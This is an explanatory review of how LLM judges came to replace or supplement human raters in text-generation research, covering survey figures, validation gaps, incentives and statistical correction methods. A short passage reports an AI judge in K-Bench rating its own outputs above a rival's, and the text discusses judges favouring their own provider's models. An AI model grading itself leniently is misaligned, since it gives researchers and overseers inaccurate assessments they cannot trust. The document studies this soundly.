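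Pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The openings cover all kinds of AI training work, not just writing rubrics, and advertised rates don't show how many hours people get. For law, medicine and finance, the site's *AI Training Rate Card* lists typical rates from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. In an undated advertisement on jobRxiv, a job site for scientists, Mercor seeks senior mathematicians to write problems, solutions and proofs that "define what 'correct' looks like".

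## How far the practice spread, and what drove it

By 2025, papers on text generation were more likely to use an LLM judge than to report human evaluation. Yang and colleagues found this by analysing the 3,334 papers on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation among the 14,171 published at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out tasks such as code generation, where a program can check the output. LLM judges appeared in under 1 percent of the analysed papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent over the six years. For translation, BLEU was still the most common metric.

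About 95 percent of the papers used automatic metrics such as BLEU, so most teams used an LLM judge alongside their older metrics. Nearly half of the papers in 2020 had no human evaluation, so many teams that adopted a judge had no human raters to replace.

### The validation gap

Yang and colleagues also checked whether researchers had compared their judge models with people.

| Papers from 2020 to 2025 | Number | Share of papers with an LLM judge |
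|---|---|---|
| Used an LLM judge | 679 | 100% |
| Also reported human evaluation | 433 | 64% |
| Compared the judge with people | 254 | 37% |

The study also gives two lower validation rates, both as shares of all papers. The abstract's figure of under 8 percent is 254 of 3,334 papers, most of which had no LLM judge to validate. The figure for 2025 is 16 percent, but only 46 percent of that year's papers used a judge, so about 35 percent of the papers with a judge validated it.

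In the survey, 246 papers used an LLM judge and reported no human evaluation. Some of them may have had a good reason, such as an earlier validation of the same judge on the same task, but the survey didn't count these separately.

The researchers had language models read the papers, at a total cost of about $50. Three open models answered questions about each paper, and a fourth checked and corrected the combined answers. To test this method, 11 researchers annotated 110 of the papers by hand. The models' final answers matched theirs 95 percent of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge, and 90 percent on whether it used human evaluation. Nearly all the errors were false positives, so the survey's figures for both practices may be slightly too high.

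It was harder to determine whether a paper had compared its judge with people. In a sample of 90 papers, two human annotators agreed on this for only 76 percent of them, and the model matched their combined answer for 89 percent. The 37 percent figure is therefore approximate.

### Whether judges replaced people

Human evaluation declined as LLM judges spread. But by the survey's counts, 64 percent of papers that used a judge also reported human evaluation, compared with 48 percent of papers without one. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation. They concluded that the growth of LLM judges doesn't mean the judges are replacing people.

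The regression rules out only the simplest kind of substitution. It compares different papers, so it can't show what a team would have done without a judge model. Teams that care about evaluation may use more of every method. The survey also recorded only whether a paper had human evaluation, so a team that cut its human study from 500 outputs to 50 would count the same as before. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues see a possible substitution effect in dialogue, summarisation and question answering.

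Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked at 9,172 papers from an overlapping set of conferences, focusing on long-form generation (free-form text such as summaries, stories and conversations). Adding up their counts by year gives the following.

| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
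| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluation rose by half in 2025, but the number of papers on long-form generation more than doubled, so human evaluation covered a smaller share of the work. Language models sorted these papers too, and when people read 356 of the papers the models had accepted, they found that 72 did not belong.

Both surveys cover only language-processing conferences, so they don't measure how common LLM judges are in company reports or other sciences. The closest count for social science is the review by Baumann and colleagues, who found that more than half of the papers that recommended labelling with models didn't mention validation.

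### The state of the human baseline

Comparing an AI judge with people is only useful if the human evaluation was sound, and readers often can't tell whether it was. Mei and colleagues read in full 284 papers that included human evaluation and checked each for 20 details, such as how many people took part and what instructions they got. Even a brief mention counted. The median paper reported seven of the 20.

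Only about half of the papers included the raters' instructions, and 23 percent didn't give the number of raters. Fewer than half reported how well the raters agreed, and about a tenth gave a measure of statistical uncertainty. None used a power analysis, the standard way to work out how many judgments a study needs. Among papers that gave the figures, the most common number of raters was three and the median number of items was 170.

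Papers that used people to check an LLM judge were not noticeably better documented. Mei and colleagues say this use of human evaluation is increasing, but their figures are less clear. At one conference, EMNLP, the share of papers in which people and models judged the same qualities rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, then fell to 12 percent in 2025. A language model extracted these figures, and on this question it matched human annotators only 76 percent of the time.

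Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also used LLM judges, and a fifth of those relied on the judge alone for some qualities. A paper might have people rate a story's coherence and a model rate its creativity. A reader who sees that such a paper includes human evaluation could easily assume that people rated every quality.

### Outputs that older metrics couldn't score

Researchers had good reason to want an alternative to BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a text with a human-written reference. In his history of the field, Reiter points out that this comparison makes little sense when the model's text may be better. LLMs also nearly always write fluently, so researchers now care more about whether a text is accurate, complete and suited to its context, which word matching tests poorly. Papers on long-form generation, where this weakness matters, also became more common, rising from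 about a third of those in Mei's survey in 2023 to half by 2025.

The spread of LLM judges fits this explanation. Their use grew quickly from 2023 in dialogue, summarisation and question answering, where an output can be good without resembling any reference. Translation researchers, who had reference translations and trained metrics, hardly used them until 2025.

A team that would never have paid for human evaluation could realistically choose only between an LLM judge and another word-matching score. Reiter, who had spent years criticising BLEU, wrote in his 2025 blog post that LLM judges are much better than such scores when used carefully, and that they often have some power to predict how useful a text will be in the real world. Human evaluation was also often poor.

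This is a convincing defence of using LLM judges, but it doesn't justify using them unchecked, which Reiter says many researchers do. Yang and colleagues collected results from 70 papers that had compared LLM judges with people. The typical correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, and it varied widely from study to study. The correlation for fluency may be low partly because of the texts. If nearly every text is fluent, the ratings hardly differ, and even a good judge will correlate weakly with people. A team can't tell whether it has a poor judge or uniformly fluent texts without looking at some human ratings.

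### Cost and scarce raters

Cost or speed was part of the argument for AI graders in every field covered so far, and researchers felt both pressures before LLM judges existed. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with 18 people who work on text generation and a survey of 61, all conducted before the release of ChatGPT. Asked which resources limited evaluation most, half of the respondents put expert annotators in their top three, and 37 percent included the cost of crowdsourcing, which academics were more likely than others to name.

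Many respondents were already limiting their use of human evaluation. Among those who used crowd workers, 47 percent said they always or often did so only for models that had first scored well on automatic metrics. One interviewee described a "huge search space" of possible models, from which the team picked those with good scores. A model that people would have liked might never reach a human rater if its BLEU score was low.

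Human evaluation grew in 2025, but more slowly than the number of papers. A shortage of raters would also explain this, as would a change in what researchers thought necessary. The counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Cost is a much weaker explanation for the lack of validation. In Yang's survey, 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human evaluation but reported no comparison between them, even though the teams had already paid for the human ratings. In about three-quarters of these papers, people and the judge assessed at least one of the same qualities. Some teams may have had people and the judge rate different outputs, so a comparison would have taken extra work, but many would probably have needed to calculate only one more number.

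### Publishing and the demand for numbers

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces machine learning's preference for a single score to a funding crisis. For about three decades, DARPA gave a few leading AI researchers large grants with little oversight. Its managers often couldn't assess the work. One history quoted in the paper says the managers judged progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented their results.

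AI lost its funding in the 1980s after failing to meet expectations. Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they hadn't used to build their systems, the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and the next year it won easily against more teams. The contests were scored by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignored whether a mistake changed the meaning of a sentence. But the results settled a dispute between the two approaches that years of argument had not. Similar contests spread to other areas of AI, and a record benchmark score eventually became nearly required for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

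Many researchers think this was good for the field. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they broke the rules of statistics and worked anyway. Others think the habit has gone too far. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, accuse computational linguistics of a growing obsession with tables of numbers. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should value new ideas above small gains on a leaderboard.

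An LLM judge lets researchers keep working this way when there is no right answer to count, because it can give a story or a piece of advice a score that fits in a table. Anyone could check the answers in the speech contests by listening to the recordings, but there is no similar way to check a judge's score for a story. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, so the link to LLM judges is a plausible inference.

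Interviews show the pressure to publish more directly. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many said that the field rewards benchmark results above everything else. One said that a typical paper's immediate goal was "to get another 2%" and a bold entry in the results table. The interviewees felt that a better benchmark score was the only result reviewers would accept without further justification.

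Some also worried about who the reviewers were. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues each year had grown from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and a senior industry researcher said reviewers were now mostly junior. Reiter similarly complains in his history that researchers feel they must publish a lot, that reviewers often take little interest in whether a metric is valid, and that this encourages "quick and dirty" evaluation.

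In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 90 percent of academics said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper. 67 percent named existing standards and practices among their top three considerations when choosing methods, and only 12 percent named performance in real use.

These sources document what researchers believe about their field, not how reviewers treat a paper with an unvalidated judge. Finding that out would require comparing the reviews or acceptance rates of papers with and without validation, which none of these studies did. The interviews and the survey also took place before LLM judges were common, and both teams found participants partly through personal recommendations. Reviewers may even have slowed the decline of human evaluation by asking authors to include it.

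Researchers also want scores they can compare with those in earlier papers. This explains the survival of BLEU better than the rise of LLM judges, whose scores change with the prompt and the model. Ready-made tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval made scores comparable for a while, because everyone used the same questions and judge. After GPT-4 was withdrawn, new results could no longer be compared directly with many earlier ones.

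The habit of using many metrics also made it easy to add an LLM judge. In the 2022 survey, 54 percent agreed that it is good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. One interviewee said, "you kind of just throw it all at the wall". A team that works this way can add the judge's scores as another column in its results table without deciding whether they deserve more trust than the other metrics.

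### What model sellers stood to gain

Reiter strongly suspects that OpenAI and other companies that sell language models promote evaluations that make their own systems look good, and says that they treat evaluation as marketing. His suspicion concerns the choice of tests more than the use of LLM judges, which he thinks are an improvement.

Financial links are easier to document. Zheng and colleagues thank Google, Microsoft and nine other organisations for gifts that partly supported the MT-Bench study. OpenAI, whose model did best as a judge, isn't on the list. It later published HealthBench and PaperBench with its own models as the official graders. Companies that sell models also earn money when researchers pay to use them as judges.

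None of this shows that companies caused the spread of LLM judges, and some facts suggest otherwise. Zheng and colleagues published their judges' biases along with the agreement figures, and OpenAI kept human experts as the main graders for GDPval. Gifts from industry are common in this research, including research that makes the practice look worse. Google supported Mei and colleagues' survey. The evidence that commercial influence drove the adoption of LLM judges is weaker than the evidence that cost or pressure to publish did.

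### How a chatbot result became a general licence

A team that doesn't validate its own judge can cite a study that validated one, usually the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues propose LLM judges "for chatbot evaluation" in their conclusion. They then say that agreement of over 80 percent establishes "a foundation for an LLM-based evaluation framework", which sounds much broader.

Later papers dropped the conditions one at a time. In their 2024 survey of LLM judges, Li and colleagues list MT-Bench as an 80-question benchmark for "General Performance" that also tests for several biases. *Democratizing LLMs* applied the agreement figure to the older Vicuna questions, and the study of AI therapists cited the same figure to support grading empathy, though the original study had tested neither.

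Even a paper critical of LLM judges can leave out details of the evidence. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that the MT-Bench evidence was in English, an important limit that many papers ignore. But it summarises the finding as frontier models matching human judgment at over 80 percent agreement. This summary doesn't mention that the figure excludes ties, or that it came from models that are now more than three years old.

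Before LLM judges existed, researchers already had a habit of using measures outside the tasks for which they had been validated. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents said that they always or often used metrics developed for other text-generation tasks, as researchers had done when they applied BLEU, a translation metric, to dialogue. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) described how AI researchers similarly treated a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress, although it was doubtful that the benchmarks could measure anything so broad. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same pattern in other sciences, where researchers use benchmark scores to support claims that the benchmarks were never designed to test.

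Relying on another team's validation of a judge is risky because a judge's accuracy depends so much on the task. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judge models on several benchmarks, some models moved by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. A team that picked its judge from one of these rankings could end up with one of the worst judges for its own task.

A handful of papers can show how the conditions disappeared, but not how often this happens. Yang and colleagues didn't record researchers' reasons for skipping validation, so their survey can't show how many of the 425 papers without a comparison relied on the MT-Bench result. Some researchers may have cited it because they believed it covered their task, and others because they expected reviewers to accept it, but the citation alone doesn't show which.

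Others noticed the limits. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that MT-Bench has few questions and that researchers had done too little to check the judges they used to label large datasets. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) cites the MT-Bench study only as evidence about "general chat tasks". It examined the accuracy of answers from search-based systems and AI agents, so its researchers compared LLM judges with human raters on 1,994 items from six datasets.

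## What would justify replacing human raters

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a paper on answering questions about recorded meetings, still relies on the MT-Bench result to justify using an LLM judge. A team that wants to replace its raters needs evidence about its own judge on its own task. Some recent tests can provide that evidence with human labels for only about 100 items.

### Four assumptions

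Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed commonly cited papers on LLM judges and found four assumptions behind the use of these judges: that models can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they make evaluation scalable, and that they are cheap.

Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a model's scores correlate with human ones. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and it works only if the human scores are themselves valid, which Chehbouni and colleagues doubt. The mismatched fluency instructions in the SummEval studies weaken the comparison further. One prompt labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

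Researchers often reason that a model that can do a task can also judge it. But a model that is weak at maths will probably also be a weak judge of maths. Models' explanations also make them look more competent than they are. Several studies found that a judge matches human ratings more closely when it explains its verdict, but Chehbouni and colleagues found no study that checked whether the explanation reflected how the model reached that verdict.

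They object to the scalability argument because developers now use the same kinds of model to label training data, supply rewards and run the final test, so no stage is independent of the others. They accept that LLM judges are usually cheaper than people, but point out that researchers once praised Mechanical Turk for being cheap too, before the quality of its data declined. This is a fair warning against choosing a method for its price, but it is the weakest of the four objections, because crowd work got worse over time while models have improved.

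### When noisy human labels are an excuse

Defenders of LLM judges reply that human labels are noisy too, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. They are right when the human errors are random. If people mislabel a random 10 percent of yes-or-no items, a perfect judge will agree with them only 90 percent of the time. Similarly, a perfect judge's expected correlation with human labels is at most the square root of the labels' reliability, so a reliability of 0.81 allows a correlation of 0.90. A judge close to that limit may be better than its agreement figure suggests.

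The reply fails when the raters consistently measure something else. SummEval includes ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge model with both groups. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

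Random error can't explain this gap. Each worker's ratings correlated with the other workers' at about 0.62, and the crowd's average ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.91. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did. The crowd's scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they couldn't be used to compare systems.

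Narayanan couldn't determine why the groups differed. The experts had seen each other's first scores before settling on their final ones, but the crowd workers had not, and the result comes from one dataset. Still, it shows that a team could report that a judge was well validated or worthless depending on whether it had hired experts or crowd workers.

*Beyond correlation* (2024), by Elangovan and colleagues, found that comparing an AI judge with human raters makes the judge look better than it is on items the raters are unsure about.

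| Items | Two people agree | The judge and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clear items | 95% | 84% |
| 50 ambiguous items | 55% | 66% |
| All 100 items | 75% | 75% |

On the ambiguous items, the judge does better than a second person just by choosing the more popular answer. Overall it seems to match human agreement, but on the items with a clear answer it disagrees with people three times as often as they disagree with each other.

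Some items have more than one defensible rating. Narayanan points to work by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes between making raters choose one rating and letting them give every rating they find acceptable. If a summary deserves either a 3 or a 4, two raters who would accept both may still record different numbers when they have to choose one. A judge that answers 3 will then seem to disagree with one of them. Collecting all the acceptable ratings would distinguish that judge from one that answers 1.

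### Tests across many tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. GPT-4o did best on average, but its results varied widely. The table compares these results with how well a single person matched the combined human verdict.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
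|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Switchboard (plausibility of replies in phone conversations) | Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Topical Chat (yes-or-no qualities of dialogue) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (safety of chatbot conversations) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

A negative kappa means that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive items, and the researchers filled those gaps with random answers. Random answers would pull kappa towards zero, but not below it.

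Bavaresco and colleagues also found that models correlated better with non-experts than with experts, the opposite of Narayanan's result. Narayanan's comparison is fairer because the experts and crowd workers rated the same summaries, while Bavaresco and colleagues compared different datasets. A team can't tell from either result whether its own judge will rate more like an expert or a non-expert.

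For questions with checkable answers, researchers can avoid human opinion. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a separate benchmark despite the name, had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept 350 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent as a judge, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting, scored 80.9 percent.

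The researchers described GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. This understates its performance, because a judge that guessed at random each time would get both orders right on only 25 percent of pairs. The test was also harder for GPT-4o because every pair came from a question it had sometimes got wrong. When the researchers built the pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, Claude's score fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent.

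On JudgeBench, models were nearly as good at checking answers as at producing them overall, though people often assume that checking is easier. The difference between the two abilities varied by subject.

| Model and subject | Solved the problem | Picked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all subjects | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all subjects | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 59% | 75% |
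| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 88% | 64% |

Special training can partly separate them. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the general model it was built on. Some of that gain comes from the format, because a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict.

These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones do well on some demanding work. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a kappa of 0.73 with the majority verdict of experts, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.72. The team chose GPT-5.4 because its mistakes were more balanced. It passed 66.3 percent of the items, compared with 67.7 percent for the experts, while the Gemini and Claude judges were much more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

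The team also concluded that judges weren't lenient towards models from their own provider, because each judge agreed least with experts about those models. But leniency would also lower a judge's agreement with experts, so this result doesn't rule it out.

*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real scientific requests, gives a reason to keep checking AI graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its three judges, scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40 and itself at 7.90. The other two judges reversed that ranking, giving Claude an average of 8.22 and Sol 8.11. One of those two was also a contestant, so their scores aren't neutral either.

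Current judges can give similar averages and still disagree about the top of a ranking. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, three judges gave average pass rates between 62.3 and 65.4 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

The right judge also depends on whether a team needs pass-or-fail decisions or a ranking. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B was no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the price. Opus was better at ranking proofs by quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper judges.

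### Whether a judge notices what changed

A judge that ignores irrelevant changes may also ignore relevant ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how seven judges responded to both kinds of change when deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits altered only the claim's style, while others altered its meaning, for instance by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

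The researchers had the judges give graded scores and set the cut-offs so that at least 90 percent of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit. At those settings, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more confident.

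The cut-offs may explain part of the low figure, because a judge that lowered its score without crossing a cut-off counted as missing the change. The study also covers only one kind of judgement. Even so, these judges would have scored very well on an ordinary consistency test.

Other judges fail the easier half of the test. Dev and colleagues found that layout changes, such as extra blank lines, often affected verdicts more than paraphrasing did, though the study used only ten texts from most benchmarks.

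Chen and colleagues also checked whether agreement with well-known human labels shows that a judge evaluates the content of answers. Simple predictors that used only surface features of the two answers reproduced 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes. A new judge that agrees with those votes at a similar rate might have learned little more than the surface features of popular answers.

### The alternative annotator test

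*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a clear rule for when a judge is good enough, which none of these results provides. The rule requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks who matches the remaining annotators better, that person or the judge. For each annotator, it uses two shares:

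J = share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as this annotator does

H = share of items on which this annotator matches the others at least as well as the judge does

Ties count towards both, so J and H can add up to more than 1. The judge beats the annotator if J exceeds H − ε by more than chance would explain. The term ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against trained annotators and 0.2 against experts. The judge passes if, after a correction for running several tests, it beats at least half of the annotators.

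Suppose three experts label 100 items, and for each of them J is 0.80 and H is 0.85. The experts match each other slightly better than the judge matches them, yet the judge beats all three with an allowance of 0.2 and none with an allowance of 0.1. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. The recommended allowance is largest where the judge would replace experts, though a hospital might reasonably want it to be smallest there.

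Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. GPT-4o beat nine of ten annotators at labelling opinions in restaurant reviews. When the models rated emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

Failing the test doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the MT-Bench raters. When raters disagree a lot, as these did, the test is unlikely to detect that a judge is good enough. Calderon and colleagues see this as a useful warning that the instructions or the annotators may be at fault.

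J can also mislead when most items should get the same label. On SummEval, a small Mistral model had a higher average J than GPT-4o, although its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. The researchers blame this partly on unbalanced labels and offer a modified test for such cases. Like the translation tests, this one can't reveal mistakes that the annotators share, because the best possible judge predicts their majority vote.

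The original test requires all annotators to label the same items, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by replacing one human label per item with the judge's and checking whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed about half of the cases tried.

### Correcting a judge's scores

A team can also keep an imperfect judge and correct for its errors. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones. A model's score is then:

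score = 0.9 × share of good answers + 0.2 × share of bad answers

Models that are right 50 and 60 percent of the time score 55 and 62, so the order is correct but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. Now suppose the weaker model belongs to the judge's own family, and the judge passes 30 percent of that family's bad answers. The weaker model then scores 60, two points behind. If the judge passed 35 percent of them, the weaker model would score 62.5 and rank first.

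A team that knew the judge's usual error rates could try to correct the score for them. For the better model, (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) gives the correct 60 percent. For the weaker one, the same formula gives 57 percent instead of 50, because the judge's error rates are different for that model. The team therefore has to check the judge separately on each model it compares.

Prediction-powered inference does this with a small random sample of human labels:

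corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (human score − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 60 percent of the weaker model's 10,000 answers. People mark 200 of the answers and accept 102, or 51 percent, while the judge accepts 121 of the same 200, or 60.5 percent. The corrected score is 60 + (51 − 60.5) = 50.5 percent. If the human marks are right, this method gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is.

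The judge makes the estimate more precise, so the team needs fewer human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on random samples, the largest share of labels any unbiased method can save is ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. It also proves that this share is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least 50 percent of the time but no more often than the graded model answers correctly.

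The table applies their formula to the judge in the example.

| Model being graded | Truly right | Judge's score | Judge's agreement with the truth | Most human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, other family | 50% | 55% | 85% | 49% |
| Weaker model, judge's family | 50% | 60% | 80% | 38% |
| Better model | 60% | 62% | 86% | 50% |
| Leading model | 90% | 83% | 89% | 31% |

The judge is most accurate on the leading model, yet it saves the fewest human labels there. Out of 100 answers from that model, the judge rejects 17, and 9 of those are good. Its rejections carry little information because the model makes so few real errors.

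Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in real data. When GPT-4 judged the six MT-Bench chatbots, the possible saving in labels never reached half. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it exceeded half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In earlier studies, the method rarely saved more than about a third of the labels.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised grader. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Developers who test cheap, weaker models can therefore gain more than those who test the newest ones.

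Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate guarantees little by itself. A judge with 85 percent agreement could, in the worst case, overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so a team could safely rank only models more than 30 points apart. Real judges' errors are rarely that lopsided, but even an answer key that looks unbiased can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the key. A model that gets the same 80 right plus ten more will match the key on 90 questions, while a model that gets the same 80 plus 15 more will match it on only 85.

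Some decisions turn on whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true failures into a limit on failures flagged by the judge:

judged limit = false alarms + (catches − false alarms) × true limit

"Catches" is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and "false alarms" is the share of good answers that it flags. In the example, these are 80 percent and 10 percent, so a limit of 25 percent on bad answers becomes a limit of 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 27.5 percent on flagged answers. The method then lowers the limit on flagged answers to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

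If the team estimated the judge's error rates from 100 human-marked answers, about 17 of them bad, the limit would drop to roughly 22 percent, even with 10,000 verdicts from the judge. A model would need a true failure rate of about 17 percent to reach that limit. The 100 human marks alone would support the same conclusion at an observed failure rate of about 18 percent, so this judge would add almost nothing. Feng and colleagues likewise find that the method beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough. The method is somewhat less precise than prediction-powered inference, but it shows the team what kinds of mistake its judge makes.

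These corrections are not yet normal practice. Feng and colleagues write that researchers mostly treat judges' outputs as ground truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which also builds a judge's error rates into its estimates, says most evaluation systems either do the same or rely on rough fixes such as combining several prompts. All the corrections treat human marks as the truth, so they would reproduce the judgments of SummEval's crowd workers.

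### What teams should report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes a form with 45 questions about a judge. It follows the model cards and datasheets that developers already use to document models and datasets. Some questions cover basic facts, such as the model's version, the date of use and the cost. Others cover what papers often leave out, including which prompts the team tried, whether it changed its criteria after seeing results, what the criteria miss, and whether anyone should measure the concept at all.

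The form has no pass mark, so a team could admit that it never tested its judge for validity and still publish, though readers would at least know. The list also has no question specifically about who the human raters were, which was decisive in Narayanan's study.

Google's guidance of October 2026 is shorter and more practical. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output, compare it with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges, each scoring a single quality. Google also suggests running at least two different models on each output.

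The comparison with experts is the most valuable part because it is the only one that tests the judge's validity. The other two parts take less work, so a hurried team may do only those.

Both proposals are voluntary. A reviewer who wanted to apply them could start by asking for the human labels behind a judge's scores, and asking who gave them and which models' outputs they covered.
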